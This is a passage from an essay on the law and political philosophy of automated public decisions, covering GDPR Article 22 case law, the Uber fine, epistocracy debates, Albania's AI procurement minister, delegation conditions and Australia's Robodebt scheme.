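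Under this proposal, Taylor could complain that the system was flawed, but a mistake in her own case would not be enough. Huq points out that criminal courts also accept some wrongful convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt instead of certainty. But a convicted person can still appeal. Even with perfect calibration, one in five people with a score of 0.8 will be eligible, and a right to a good system would not help them individually. An office could test its model thoroughly and still let claimants reach a person.

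Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that evidence of poor human judgement is not enough to justify automation, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that the existing right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, but wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency.

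### Article 22 step by step

The right that Huq and Adams-Prassl criticise is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The right applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision affects that person legally or in a similarly significant way.

Stopping a claimant's payment is a decision, and it is solely automated if the payment stops automatically whenever the score exceeds 0.7. Having a caseworker merely confirm each stop would probably not change that, because reviewers easily slip into approving whatever the system recommends. The National Law Review advises businesses that routine approval is unlikely to be enough, and that the reviewer needs the information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation.

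Losing a benefit or income from work is a significant effect, and so is being refused credit, insurance or a job. If the model only determined which file a caseworker opened first, it would usually have no such effect.

According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 as prohibiting these decisions in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody has objected. The article's wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, could otherwise mean that people have to invoke it.

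There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The benefit office would probably need legislation, because it has no contract with the cleaner and her consent would mean little if she needed the money for rent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on legislation, that legislation must contain suitable safeguards. The law therefore often allows a machine to decide first and a human reviewer to become involved only afterwards.

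The exceptions for contract, law and consent do not depend on accuracy. Using a model that is right 99 times in 100 requires one of these exceptions, just as using a model that is right 60 times in 100 does.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a consumer a loan because of a low score, the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and erase the data. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had decided whether to grant the loan. If that were right, the rules on solely automated decisions could apply to neither company. The lender could say that its staff had taken part in the decision, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number.

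The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, closed that gap. The court held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to agree, refuse or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency itself must therefore comply with Article 22 and cannot leave this to the lender.

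Under the ruling, whether a score legally counts as a decision depends on how closely its user follows it. The same score can be a decision when a bank almost always follows it, but only a piece of information when another bank weighs it against an applicant's savings. A scoring agency's legal duties therefore depend partly on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not be able to see.

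Deference is hard for courts to measure too, because a high rate of agreement with the score does not prove that a bank's staff deferred to it. Judges would also need to know what else the staff looked at, how long they took and whether they could have approved the loan.

The test could also encourage lenders to override the score more often just to escape Article 22, even if their overrides were no better than random, as most of the bail judges' were. Someone who values the right only for its effect on accuracy should find that perverse. The test makes more sense if the right is meant to ensure that somebody considers the applicant.

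The SCHUFA case concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. If courts applied the same reasoning to a model used within the benefit office, its output could count as an automated decision even though a caseworker handled every flagged claim.

### What an organisation has to explain

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) arose when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer enough information. The customer asked a second court to enforce that ruling, and that court asked the CJEU what information Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

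The answer resembles Vredenburgh's. According to the court's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the automated decision. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that the company must explain its procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. If the company claims that explaining would reveal trade secrets, the disputed information can be examined in private.

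In the benefit office, publishing the model's formula would therefore be neither necessary nor enough. The cleaner would gain more from learning that the system had counted two wage payments in one month, because she could then produce the letter about the late one.

### The Uber fine

In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 drivers complained, and the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022.

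The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The French authority's notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and fined the company €824,990,000. Uber has since stopped the violations.

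Uber disputes part of this account. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud.

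If Uber shows that employees approved the permanent deactivations, the dispute will then be about what those employees did. Uber's case would be much stronger if an employee read a driver's explanation before closing the account than if the employee clicked through a list. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Even if every driver the system suspended for fraud had taken needless detours to raise fares, Uber would still have been in violation unless one of the three exceptions applied.

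### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to recruit or assess staff. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its output and to disregard, override or reverse it. According to the National Law Review, this duty may apply even where a human formally makes the final decision, so it can cover cases that Article 22 does not. The requirements for this group of systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027.

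Corrêa and colleagues think the Act supports human oversight only partially. Among other gaps, it gives too little guidance on how organisations should arrange the work and does not specify how long oversight must last. An employer could, for example, appoint a capable overseer but give that person too many cases.

Article 22 may change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A year later, Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) still described the prohibition with its three existing exceptions.

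The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of this right. According to Mills & Reeve, an organisation can now automate a significant decision on the basis of its "legitimate interests", without needing a contract, a legal obligation or consent. It must tell people about the decision and give them a way to contest it, including human review. British law therefore relies more on people challenging decisions afterwards, which helps those who know that a machine decided and have the time to object.

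The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but Wisconsin limits the use of risk scores in sentencing. The 2016 ruling that let the state's judges consult COMPAS also held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this limit depends on how much weight the score receives. A Wisconsin judge can comply by also relying on other factors, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether the sentence would have been the same without the score.

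## Technocratic decision-making: authority for the best predictor

Article 22 and Wisconsin's rule on risk scores restrict what a machine may decide, however accurate it is. A technocrat would drop both restrictions, give authority to the most accurate decision-maker and bar anyone with a worse record from overruling it. In the benefit office, payment would stop whenever the model flagged a claim, and the caseworker could no longer restore it.

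### The case for the most accurate decider

Wrong decisions harm people, sometimes severely. If the New York bail estimates are right, up to 400 of every 1,000 defendants whom judges jailed could have gone home without any increase in missed court dates. A city that has such a model but leaves the decision to its judges is keeping people in jail so that a human can decide, which would be hard to justify to a defendant who spent a month there as a result.

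The case also rests on fairness. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation protects minorities because it leaves less room for officials' hidden biases. Zarsky even suggests that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority who could count on officials to favour them. Danaher thinks that careful designers could make an algorithm fairer than the officials it replaces, but does not endorse Zarsky's view, since programmers can build their own biases into a system.

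A consistent technocrat gives authority to the best predictor, whether human or machine. In Dane County the judge outperformed the risk tool on violent crime, so a technocrat would have left the judge in charge. Authority also need not go to a single decider. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, takes up Aristotle's point that even the wisest person would usually decide better after deliberating with the next wisest, just as several top students working together would beat the best of them on a test. Estlund adds that the others need not get a vote, because the wisest could listen to them and then decide. Similarly, the office could feed the caseworker's notes into the model and let the model decide, though it would have to test whether that works better than the model alone.

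### Experts and bosses

The technocratic argument is much older than computers. Plato held that the wise should rule, and the philosopher David Estlund calls such a system epistocracy, rule by those who know best. *Making truth safe for democracy*, an essay Estlund published in 1993, breaks the case for it into three claims:

1. Claims about what a society ought to do are, at least often, true or false.
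2. A relatively small number of people know the truth about them significantly better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold political power.

Some democrats defend democracy by denying that there are political truths to know. Estlund thinks this is a poor defence, because it makes opposition to dictatorship depend on a difficult philosophical claim that will always be disputed. It is also hard to argue that everyone's political judgement is equally good, since most people can think of someone whose judgement is terrible.

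Estlund instead rejects the inference from expertise to authority, which *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* calls the "expert/boss fallacy". Knowing what should be done does not settle who should rule. Most people have never consented to the government they live under, and an expert who claims authority over them still has to answer the question "what makes you boss?"

Under Estlund's own test, a government must be able to justify its authority to the people it rules in terms that no "qualified" objection defeats. Wanting to be king is not a qualified objection to someone else's rule, but an objection can be qualified even if it is mistaken. Suppose the pope really does know best about morals. A person who doubts this is neither crazy nor vicious, so the pope's wisdom cannot justify his ruling over that person. Estlund assumes this without arguing for it and leaves the boundary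 between qualified and disqualified objections largely open.

John Stuart Mill proposed a milder epistocracy in which everyone would have a vote and educated people would have more than one. Estlund accepts that education helps people rule wisely. But educated people might also be more racist than others, for example, and that could cancel the benefit. A citizen can reasonably raise this worry without being able to prove it.

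The hospital model that predicted costs instead of illness had this kind of hidden fault. A Black patient who suspected it before researchers tested the model would have had a reasonable objection but no evidence. But researchers could then measure the fault by running the model on thousands of records, which nobody could easily do with Mill's educated voters. Testing can therefore settle some objections to a model that would remain unresolved against a human elite.

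Estlund's critics think the acceptability test is too strict. Mulligan argues that it would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. A democrat can reply that people who lose one vote may win the next, whereas epistocracy places some people permanently under others and so needs a stronger justification. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that Estlund's argument does not block every form of epistocracy. Danaher draws on this critique to point out that a group might know best about only a few decisions, and only for a time. That description fits a model that is good at spotting ineligible claims but not at other tasks.

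In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter accepts that expertise can ground legitimate authority, but argues that complex political issues often lack experts who are reliable enough. This suggests separating the technocrat's claim about prediction from the claim about what to decide. After a well-run test, it may be unreasonable to deny that a model predicts missed court dates better than judges do, but it is still reasonable to deny that the model can determine who belongs in jail, because that depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with a month in a cell. Estlund's objection therefore has much more force against a model's target and threshold than against its scores. A technocrat could concede this and let parliament set both, but the model's authority would then come partly from parliament, not from accuracy alone.

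### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Legitimacy is what a public decision procedure needs to exercise authority rightfully. The 2024 paper *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues that critics of automated decisions often use the word without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Danaher is an exception, and starts from three accounts of what makes a procedure legitimate.

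On a purely instrumental account, a procedure's legitimacy depends only on how well it achieves its aims. The technocratic argument depends on something close to this. On a purely procedural account, legitimacy depends on how people reach the decision, for example whether those affected can understand the process and contribute to it. Danaher prefers a mixed account that counts both. Under the purely instrumental account, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that helped it find the truth, while under the purely procedural one, a respectful hearing would excuse a plainly disastrous decision.

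Danaher then separates two complaints about algorithms. One is that organisations collect and use people's data secretly, without their consent. The other is opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasoning behind the output. Privacy law mostly deals with secrecy, and an algorithm can stay opaque after the secrecy ends. If the benefit office showed the cleaner every record it held about her, she would know what went into the model but still might not know why two wages in one month counted against her.

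Some of Amazon's warehouses show how opacity can grow out of a sensible choice. Software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This wastes less space and stock than sorting goods by type, but a worker can no longer find anything without the software. Everyone understands the purpose of the system, yet nobody could keep track of it in their head. Danaher fears that the same thing could happen to public decisions, and puts the argument in three steps:

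1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits the scope for both.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

Danaher thinks claimants need to know more than that the model is used to find claims that are probably ineligible. A state that coerces people while respecting them as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors it relies on, though not every detail of the calculation. Engineers could try to build systems that people understand at this level, but companies and governments often keep their systems secret, learned models produce their own rules, and each new program runs on top of many older ones.

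*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that the problem of opacity may be overestimated, because many systems use simple models and researchers have promising ways to explain individual outputs of complex ones. Kentucky's old points table was completely transparent, but defendants had no say in whether the lack of a settled address should count two points against them. Clear models may therefore meet the demand for comprehension without meeting the demand for participation.

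Danaher sees little hope in simply refusing to use such systems, because they are everywhere, people often forget they are there, and they do a lot of good. A short-staffed tax office, for example, can use them to find evasion and raise money for public services. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, also thinks governments have good reasons to rely on algorithms despite worries about legitimacy.

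Restoring human participation while keeping the systems is also hard. Human reviewers may not understand an opaque model. If lawmakers allow only models that specialists can understand, ordinary citizens must defer to the specialists, which brings back epistocracy. Danaher also considers drugs or implants that improve people's thinking, but these would have to work far better than anything available, and everyone would need access to them. Citizens could record officials' conduct themselves, but the recordings would not explain how a model reaches its results.

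The last proposal is to give each person an AI assistant. Danaher objects that people would depend on whoever built the assistant, and would still be accepting conclusions they had not reached themselves. In chess teams that paired people with computers, the strongest players were not always the best partners, because they second-guessed the machine too often. Chatbots have since made such assistants common. The cleaner can show a chatbot her decision letter and ask what evidence to send, which could well get her money back. But the chatbot cannot explain a model that the office keeps secret, and she is deferring again if she simply follows its advice.

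Danaher concludes that some combination of human review and better-equipped citizens may be the most workable answer, but is pessimistic about achieving it in time.

### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity can make a government illegitimate only by leading it to violate the public's rights or its own obligations to the public. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. Standards developed for human rulers therefore apply to them with less force, and critics of algocracy need new arguments.

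The first half of this argument is persuasive. Few drivers understand the program that times a city's traffic lights, and that wrongs hardly anyone. A claimant who cannot learn why her payment stopped is in a different position, because she does not know that a letter from her employer would help. Volkov explains the difference by what each person loses.

The second half of the argument is harder to accept as a defence of real systems. Although the model has no obligations to the cleaner, the office that runs it and the minister do. Officials keep their obligations to the public as long as they choose the system and enforce its output. The argument would matter more for an imagined state in which no person was responsible for what the algorithm did.

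Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, opposes Volkov by treating opacity as a defect in itself. Abiri argues that power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightfully exercised, which they cannot do without access to the reasons behind it, however accurate the system is. But Abiri accepts "credible substitutes" for reasons. This concession is important because many claimants who will never follow a model's workings could follow a report from an inspector they trusted.

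People also constantly rely on reasoning they cannot follow. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, calls this a division of deliberative labour. One child may avoid a hot stove because she knows it burns, and another only because his parents told him to, but neither gets burned. Patients who take a doctor's advice are like the second child. Ferreira argues that such reliance is often good because it lets people achieve more than they could by working everything out alone. An inscrutable process should therefore be judged by whether it achieves the ends people use it for.

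This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is always irresponsible to follow an opaque model. It helps the technocrat less, because Ferreira assumes that the process works and that its aim is worthwhile, and claimants may dispute both. Claimants also usually have only one benefit office, whereas a patient can go to another doctor. Ferreira also argues that designers cannot blame the data, because they choose a system's training data, its aim and its part in a decision, and people can hold them and their clients to account for those choices.

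### Lazar on ends, procedures and authority

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that governing through algorithms can be justified if the power serves justified ends, and if those who use it follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it. Lazar focuses on the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines and marketplaces. These systems can monitor what people do and intervene immediately, so they govern people's dealings even when no state is involved.

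Uber is one of Lazar's examples of such a system, and its suspension of drivers' accounts shows why accuracy cannot satisfy all three conditions. If its software detected fraud perfectly, the company would be pursuing a justified end effectively. But a driver might still have had no fair chance to reply, and Uber would still need to justify being the one to decide whether that driver could work.

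In another paper, summarised in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, Lazar argues that governing power has a "publicity requirement", meaning that the public must be able to know about it and, if necessary, challenge it. The growing use of opaque systems may make that impossible. The requirement also explains why secrecy is more than a privacy problem, since people cannot challenge a rule they do not know exists, even if they would find it easy to understand.

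### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. The government gave no details about human oversight or the risk of someone manipulating the system. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents.

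Tenders had long been a source of corruption scandals in Albania, and Rama argued that Diella had no personal interests. The opposition called the appointment "unconstitutional". MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports both claims and notes that the government did not intend to delegate procurement exclusively to Diella.

The project soon attracted accusations of corruption. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. In September 2026, 24 Orë's *OCCRP* reported on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. According to its headline, the agency that created Diella was under investigation for rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026)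 also describes an investigation into alleged bid-rigging. These allegations concern the agency's conduct, not decisions that Diella made.

Diella's role seems much smaller than the one Rama announced. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still planning to bring AI into procurement, with a target of autumn the following year. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a new centralised procurement model in a video message in November 2026.

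At the presentation of the same model, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would handle a range of procurement processes. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. This is a substantial retreat from the original promise, and a sensible one, since losing bidders have little reason to trust a result they cannot inspect.

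None of this shows how well an AI system would award contracts. But even if nobody could bribe the system, officials could still rig the rules it applied. Suppose that two firms bid to build a road. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and 70 for quality, and the more expensive one gets 90 for each. If price counts for 60% of the total, the more expensive bid wins by 90 to 88. If price counts for 80%, the cheaper bid wins by 94 to 90. An official who knew roughly what each firm would offer could therefore favour one of them by choosing the weights, without touching the AI. Officials could also write the specification so that only one firm could meet it. And whoever maintains the software may be able to change it, so bidders have to trust the agency behind Diella as well as the program.

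### What technocratic authority depends on

The weights in a tender, like the benefit office's threshold, are value judgements that look like technical settings. Under a technocratic arrangement, the engineers or suppliers who choose these settings can end up making policy even though nobody decided that they should.

Power may also become increasingly concentrated. If a model is given authority to stop payments because it outperforms caseworkers, the same argument will justify letting it set the size of each payment once it is better at that too. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the extreme case of a system that is more capable than any human institution at every task, and finds that the pressure to widen its role would never end. People could also lose the ability to check its work, which would undermine Raz's account of authority as well,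 since people need to be able to assess an authority's record before they can rely on it.

Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. On this view, a benevolent and highly accurate system would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

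Elections offer little protection if accuracy alone gives the model its authority. Voters who object to twenty wrongly stopped payments in every 100 flags can remove a minister who accepts that rate, but their objection would not remove the model, because a technocrat would replace it only with something more accurate. The minister can also tell them that the decision was not political.

Technocratic decision-making therefore depends more on audits than the other arrangements do. A minister whose department makes mistakes still holds office under the law, but if a model's accuracy figures turn out to be wrong, there is no other justification for letting it decide. Appeals cannot replace audits, because a technocrat has no reason to let a less accurate reviewer reverse the model, except perhaps when a claimant brings evidence that the model was never given.

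An audit needs an aim to measure against, and the choice of aim can matter more than the measurement. An auditor who checked only how well the hospital model predicted costs would have passed it. The public therefore needs a say in the aim before the audit begins. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on democratising algorithmic governance, also emphasises public control. It argues that publishing a system's details, or telling people what would have changed their result, can leave them dependent on experts. Explanations, it argues, should instead help the public scrutinise the power being exercised and see who is responsible for it.

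Estlund asked in a 1993 essay, "Who will know the knowers?" With an algorithm, the answer depends on who chooses the test of its performance and who runs it. If a benefit office's supplier does both, claimants have only the supplier's word that its model decides better than a caseworker.

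## Delegated decision-making: handing over a task and keeping responsibility

A minister can delegate a task to a model without claiming that the model makes the best decisions. The minister's authority comes from the law, and the minister delegates a small part of it to the model on terms the minister can change. How much this protects claimants depends on those terms.

### The conditions of a delegation

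Ministers have always delegated decisions because none of them could read 1,000 claims a week. Delegating to a model requires the same conditions as delegating to a caseworker, but with a model someone has to arrange them deliberately.

| Condition | In the benefit office | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A body entitled to decide | The law lets the office stop payments to ineligible claimants | Every stopped payment is unlawful, however accurate the model |
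| A bounded task | The model flags claims from employees | Staff start using it on the self-employed, and nobody has approved or tested that |
| A stated aim | Find ineligible claims, counting a wrong stop as three times as bad as a wrong payment | The supplier aims at whatever is easiest to measure, such as money saved |
| Monitoring | Investigators check a sample of decisions every month | A firm changes its payday, and its staff lose their payments for months |
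| Power to revoke | The office can switch the model off and process claims another way | The minister learns of a fault and has to keep using the model |
| Someone who answers for the result | The minister explains mistakes to parliament and compensates claimants | The office blames the supplier, the supplier blames the data, and the claimant stays unpaid |

Doing well on the other conditions cannot make up for failing the first. For example, if an office has no power to stop a payment, buying a good model does not give it that power.

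Human delegates can also resist bad instructions, a protection that the table leaves out. A caseworker who receives a strange instruction can question it, complain to her union or quietly ignore it. A scoring model applies the instruction to every claim. A language model might raise a doubt, but an office could not count on it to do so. Monitoring therefore has to catch problems that a worried employee would once have reported.

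### What may not be delegated

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions but allows exceptions. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue for a firmer limit, which they call the non-delegable core. It covers government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or context-dependent moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person with authority must take part in making these decisions, not just supervise from a distance or review the result afterwards.

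The argument depends on distinguishing answerability from accountability. A system is answerable if people can log its outputs, inspect its logic and test its performance. Accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can punish, remove or overrule. In a democracy, authority passes from voters to parliament, then to a minister and on to a civil servant. If a program makes the final decision, that authority passes to something that cannot bear responsibility.

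The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open how well machines can judge, so better models don't weaken their case. They think these models make the problem worse, because people find it harder to second-guess a system that performs well and so feel more pressure to defer to it.

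The core of decisions reserved for humans would probably include stopping someone's rent money. This need not overwhelm the benefit office, since a caseworker spending twenty minutes on each of the 100 claims the model flags every week would need about 33 hours. The model could arguably still clear the other 900 by itself, because continuing a payment coerces nobody.

Engin and colleagues consider the objection that a second AI system could oversee the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of oversight without ending it in a person. Another objection is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but say that it improves what the system does without making anyone answerable for it.

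The remaining objection is that people write the rules a system follows, so its decisions are human decisions. Engin and colleagues reply that rules written in advance are inadequate for decisions in the core. They argue that when a program applies a principle to circumstances nobody foresaw, the people who wrote the rules have not made that decision.

But ordinary legislation also binds cases that nobody foresaw. A parliament that set an income limit in 1990 was not thinking of couriers who get their work through an app, yet the limit applies to them and is still parliament's decision. Engin and colleagues could answer that a person reads the law when such a case arises. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose work they cite, discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but somebody has to decide whether it covers a toy car. An official can consider what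 the rule is for, and a court can correct the official. If a program classifies the toy car, it may settle the question before any person has thought about it.

This answer works well for vague rules but badly for precise ones. A speeding fine is coercive, but legislators can specify in advance what counts as driving at 40 in a 30 zone, and a camera can apply the rule with no questions left to settle. Engin and colleagues include coercive decisions in the core whether or not anyone can write adequate rules for them, but in their reply they assume that nobody can. They could argue instead that someone must be accountable, but a minister can answer for automatic fines, much as ministers have long answered for letters they never read.

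A narrower principle is easier to defend. It would require a person to decide whatever the rules leave open, but would let a program apply precise rules that a legislature has approved, as long as people can challenge the result. The comparison with legislation does little to justify using a learned model, which can count late wages against claimants even though Parliament approved only the income limit.

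### Policy made by software settings

Software can restrict what a person is able to decide, even when that person makes every decision. The US Social Security Administration requires the examiners who make initial decisions on disability claims to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Talbert (2026) describes how it works in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*. eCAT takes examiners through the five steps that a regulation sets out for assessing a claim, in a series of screens with required fields. It determines the order in which examiners consider evidence, the options they see and how they explain their reasoning. It then generates the official explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

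In one update, the agency configured eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. It did not amend the regulation. Talbert presents the change as policy made through software. The change may only have stopped examiners from misapplying the regulation, in which case the agency did nothing wrong. But the same kind of setting could block a lawful line of reasoning, and a judge would see only that the examiner had not used it.

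Talbert's other example is clearer. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a tool to assess the people it detains, and it removed the tool's option to recommend release. Talbert cites a study estimating that the change halved releases.

American agencies must usually give public notice and invite comments before they adopt a binding rule. Talbert argues that a software design may need the same treatment if officials have to use it for decisions about benefits or liberty and it both limits the lawful reasoning open to them and shapes the record that courts review. Small changes to screens and workflows would be exempt.

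The benefit office could make the same kind of policy by accident. If the caseworker's screen offers "stop payment" and "clear claim" but has no button for "ask for payslips", caseworkers will ask for payslips less often, and a tribunal reading the file will think they chose not to. Whoever designed the menu will have changed how the office treats claimants, although the minister did not delegate the power to do that.

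### Robodebt

The Australian system that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how it came about, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that people on Australian benefits report their income every fortnight and that their payment for that fortnight falls as their income rises. The tax office instead had the total that each employer reported for all or part of the year. For years, the Department of Human Services had used differences between the two sets of records to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

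Under Robodebt, the system sent the recipient a request to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then worked out what the recipient should have received and issued a demand for any excess.

Suppose a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. She has earned $20,800 and owes nothing. If her employer gives only the yearly total, the system divides it by 26 and uses the result, $800, as her income for every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, she seems to have been overpaid $250 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The system would bill her for $3,250 and could add a 10% penalty.

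The yearly total helped to mislead people because it was often correct. Some recipients logged on, saw that it matched their income for the year and confirmed it, without being warned that the system would then average it. Others never saw the letter because it went to an old address. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to use averaging for most of the people it reviewed. The department also left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. It asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

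The government planned 866,857 reviews for the robodebt scheme's first three financial years, about fourteen times the old rate. According to Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

Robodebt failed the first condition of delegation. The law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income, so the department had no power to base debts on averages and could not delegate that power to a computer. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had raised this problem in late 2014. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should work on the necessary change in the law. Less than two weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. Cabinet deferred to the proposal, which did not mention averaging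 and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

If the government had asked parliament to change the law, it would have had to defend changing what people had been entitled to years earlier. The Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. Requiring a legal basis can therefore subject a bad idea to debate before anyone builds the system.

Engin and colleagues use Robodebt to illustrate how capable technology creates pressure to defer. It is an odd example, because the method was crude and officials had little reason to think it accurate. The pressure was mostly financial. Robodebt was the largest part of a package that the government expected would save $1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on removing staff from the process.

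Warnings continued after the launch. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, says he warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought "they can't possibly have done that". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November 2019 and cancelled the affected debts in 2020.

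The warnings failed partly because the people who received them had reasons to ignore them. The Commission found that public servants went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and that dishonesty and collusion kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. Monitoring is of little use if the findings go only to people who would be embarrassed by them.

### The responsibility gap

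In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". People usually blame someone for harm only if that person could have foreseen and controlled what happened. If a machine learns to behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict, it may be unfair to blame anyone. In the benefit office, the engineers never programmed the model to count late wages, the caseworker saw only a score of 0.81, and the minister relied on a competent test.

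One reply is that people can foresee the risk without foreseeing the particular mistake. The minister did not know the cleaner would lose her rent money, but did know that about 20 flags in every 100 would be wrong. Accepting that risk on other people's behalf creates a duty to answer for the results. This reply is convincing for expected errors, but less so for a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

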